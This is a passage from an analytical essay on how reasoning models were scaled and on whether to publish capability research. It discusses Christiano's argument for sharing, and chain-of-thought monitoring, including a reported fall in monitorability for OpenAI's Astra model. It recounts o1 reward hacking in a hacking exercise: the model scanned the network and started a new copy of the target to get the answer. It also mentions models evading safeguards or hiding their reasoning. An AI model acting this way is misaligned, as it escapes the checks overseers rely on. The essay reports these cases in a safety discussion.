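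| Publishing it in usable detail | January 2020 | Repeated sampling in July 2024; RL compute in October 2025 |
| Using it to allocate compute | GPT-3 in 2020, then Chinchilla | xAI for Grok 4 and probably OpenAI for o3, from their own results |
| Adoption by others, with spending to follow | Several very large models from 2021 | R1 and other rebuilds from January 2025 |

One can argue from this table that open research again supplied the measurements and builders acted on them. In 2021, Jones measured a steady rate at which search could substitute for training, and by 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson had looked for the same trade-off in language models. OpenAI's 2023 process-supervision paper, from a team that included several of o1's builders, published a test-time curve of accuracy against the number of solutions considered. It came out, with its data, sixteen months before the o1 plots. DeepSeek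 then made R1 with a published algorithm.

The third part is the weakest. There is no public record of OpenAI using a published result to decide how much compute to give o1. A builder who followed the open studies closely might also have built something else. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by using a process reward model to choose among many solutions. Snell and colleagues used such a model to guide a search, and recommended more pretraining for the hardest questions. OpenAI and DeepSeek instead had the most success with reinforcement learning on a single long chain of thought.

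Builders could still have learned from open work that extra computation on each question helps a great deal. Brown already believed this from games. He pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move at once. Such a general idea can persuade a company to start a project, but it can't be used to set a budget, as the Chinchilla formula could.

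### Building first

The opposite reading is that building came before understanding. OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek matched it, OpenAI increased its training compute tenfold for o3, and xAI raised RL compute to the level of pretraining, all before outsiders had a tested formula for how performance depends on RL compute. Khatri and colleagues later published one and wrote that scaling reinforcement learning was still "more art than science," although companies were already making some of their largest purchases in the field.

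The ScaleRL study compared methods that MiniMax and other developers had already devised while training their own models, and used them in its recipe. Its experiments took about four times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training. Few organisations would have paid for that before anyone had shown that reinforcement learning was worth scaling, which may partly explain why the public science came after the models.

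The claim that building came before understanding fits the public record of RL compute very well. Compared with the four-part sequence, publication came last instead of second, and other companies adopted a training recipe before anyone had a scaling law. The claim is less convincing for test-time compute, where the first open measurements came years before o1.

The contrast with pretraining is also smaller than it seems if "understanding" means an explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why their laws held, and their advice on model size turned out to be wrong. Builders in 2020 had a measured trend and the confidence to extend it, and so did the o1 team. The difference is that outsiders could read and check the 2020 trend.

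### Measurement inside companies

That difference suggests a third reading, in which understanding still came before building, but inside the companies rather than in published research. OpenAI tested small cases in 2021, watched the trends in its own results, and then spent heavily. xAI, by its own account, did much the same before it trained Grok 4. Each company took measurements before the next increase in compute, but its rivals learned only the result.

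The o1 team's remarks about secrecy support this. When Sequoia Capital asked Brown whether hiding the chain of thought had been contentious, he said he didn't think so and compared it to keeping a leading model's weights private. Companies had come to treat this kind of information as property.

A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that even the models might stay private. Each problem a reasoning model solves can become training data for its successor, so a developer may gain more by using a strong model internally than by selling it. Outsiders would then see only some of the models. OpenAI did release o1 and o3, but nobody outside the company knows how many versions came between them.

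Of the four parts, only publication is clearly missing. Others still adopted the method, through rebuilding, distillation and researchers changing jobs. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company had worked on reasoning for years, and that reasoning then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months.

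This reading best fits how developers decided to scale, but it is hard to test, because almost any decision can be credited to private evidence that outsiders cannot see. Noticing that performance rises with compute is also different from forecasting how far it will rise. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss before the training run had finished, but no comparable forecast is public for o1, o3 or Grok 4. A dated internal prediction, made before one of these runs and compared with the result, would settle much of the question of whether developers could forecast the gains. Without one, it remains possible that private measurements gave developers the confidence to spend more but no way to work out how much to spend.

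### Reasons to publish

Whether it is good for such measurements to be public is a separate question, and AI safety researchers were debating it before o1. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano argued for sharing test results, and some details of how people build agents from language models, even if this attracted more investment in AI. (An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions.)

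Christiano's main argument was that people prepare badly for abilities they underestimate. Developers neglect security for models they think are harmless, and governments respond to dangers they can see. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes that a model can't recognise a test or get around a safeguard. The people who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. Christiano estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of publication were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

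He also doubted that faster progress now was as costly as it looked. Suppose publication brings AI forward by one day, but c days come back later because developers have already used up the easy improvements. If a day of preparation later, with more capable systems to study, is worth v days now, the net gain is

cv − 1

days. For work on agents, Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5, and for technical safety research that v was about 2, which gives exactly zero. He was sympathetic to values of c anywhere from 0 to 0.9. With v at 2, that range runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8, so the calculation can't decide the matter. He thought v might often be much higher, especially for government policy.

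A government that regulates models by their training compute needs to know how far test-time compute can replace it, so MIRI tried to estimate the exchange rate between the two from released models. Developers could have estimated it far more accurately from their own scaling curves. But competitors can also use a scaling curve to decide where to spend, so it is more dangerous to share than a finished model's score.

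Christiano also argued that agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of AI, because they break tasks into steps that people can follow. If so, speeding up their development does less harm. A commenter who also favoured sharing disagreed, because they expected developers to train models on whole tasks with reinforcement learning. The planning would then happen inside the model, where people could inspect less of it.

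Developers did move in that direction. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking is when a model gets its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The o1 evaluations already contained a mild example. El-Kishky described a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start, and o1 scanned the network, found a way to start a new copy of the target, and made the copy output the answer.

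### Reasons to hold back

Publishing research can speed up AI progress and give more people access to new abilities. Anthropic has said it rarely publishes research on capabilities because it wants to avoid accelerating progress, and Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

R1's history illustrates both worries. DeepSeek caught up with o1 within months and published its recipe. Anyone can download R1's weights, and nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. A developer that keeps its methods private at least retains some control over who uses the resulting model and what safeguards surround it.

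Secrecy gave OpenAI less of an advantage than this suggests, however, since DeepSeek managed without the details that OpenAI had withheld. Rivals have money, chips and the chance to hire each other's staff. Safety researchers and governments usually have none of these, so secrecy can delay them for much longer.

The o1 plots showed competitors the most encouraging fact about the method, that accuracy kept rising with compute. But OpenAI left out the units, which outsiders would need to forecast when a given level of ability might arrive. If OpenAI wanted to inform the public without helping rivals, it would have made more sense to publish forecasts of ability without explaining how to reach it. The plots also advertised a new product, which probably explains their form better than any publication policy does.

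### Reading the chain of thought

For several years, the strongest safety argument for reasoning models was the one OpenAI had given for monitoring o1, that people could read the reasoning and look for warning signs. Reasoning done in a network's internal numbers is much harder to interpret. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* called readable reasoning a boon for human oversight, provided that developers kept the reasoning in language and someone supervised it properly. The essay acknowledged that a chain of thought isn't always an accurate account of how a model reached its answer.

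If that argument is right, sharing research that moves AI towards readable reasoning and away from larger models with hidden reasoning might reduce risk even as it speeds up progress. But the benefit lasts only as long as the reasoning stays readable, and competition gives developers a reason to abandon readable reasoning if another method is cheaper or works better.

In mid-2025, researchers from several organisations made this point in a paper on monitoring chains of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues were co-authors. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the paper described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

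When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its own evaluations showed a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model through its chain of thought, compared with earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol was significant at most output lengths. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reported concern that the design could make the problem worse in later systems. OpenAI said it would add more monitoring of the chain of thought to catch misaligned actions quickly, but such monitoring is less useful when the chain reveals less.

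The 2023 hope that safety and performance would favour the same method looks weaker after Astra, and so does the part of the case for sharing that depended on readable reasoning. Christiano's main argument doesn't depend on readable reasoning, since people still need to know what models can do and when they become harder to monitor. The essay on inference scaling had warned that if chains of thought were hidden, outsiders might never learn that a developer's models had stopped reasoning in language. Outsiders learned of Astra's decline in monitorability because OpenAI measured it and published the result.
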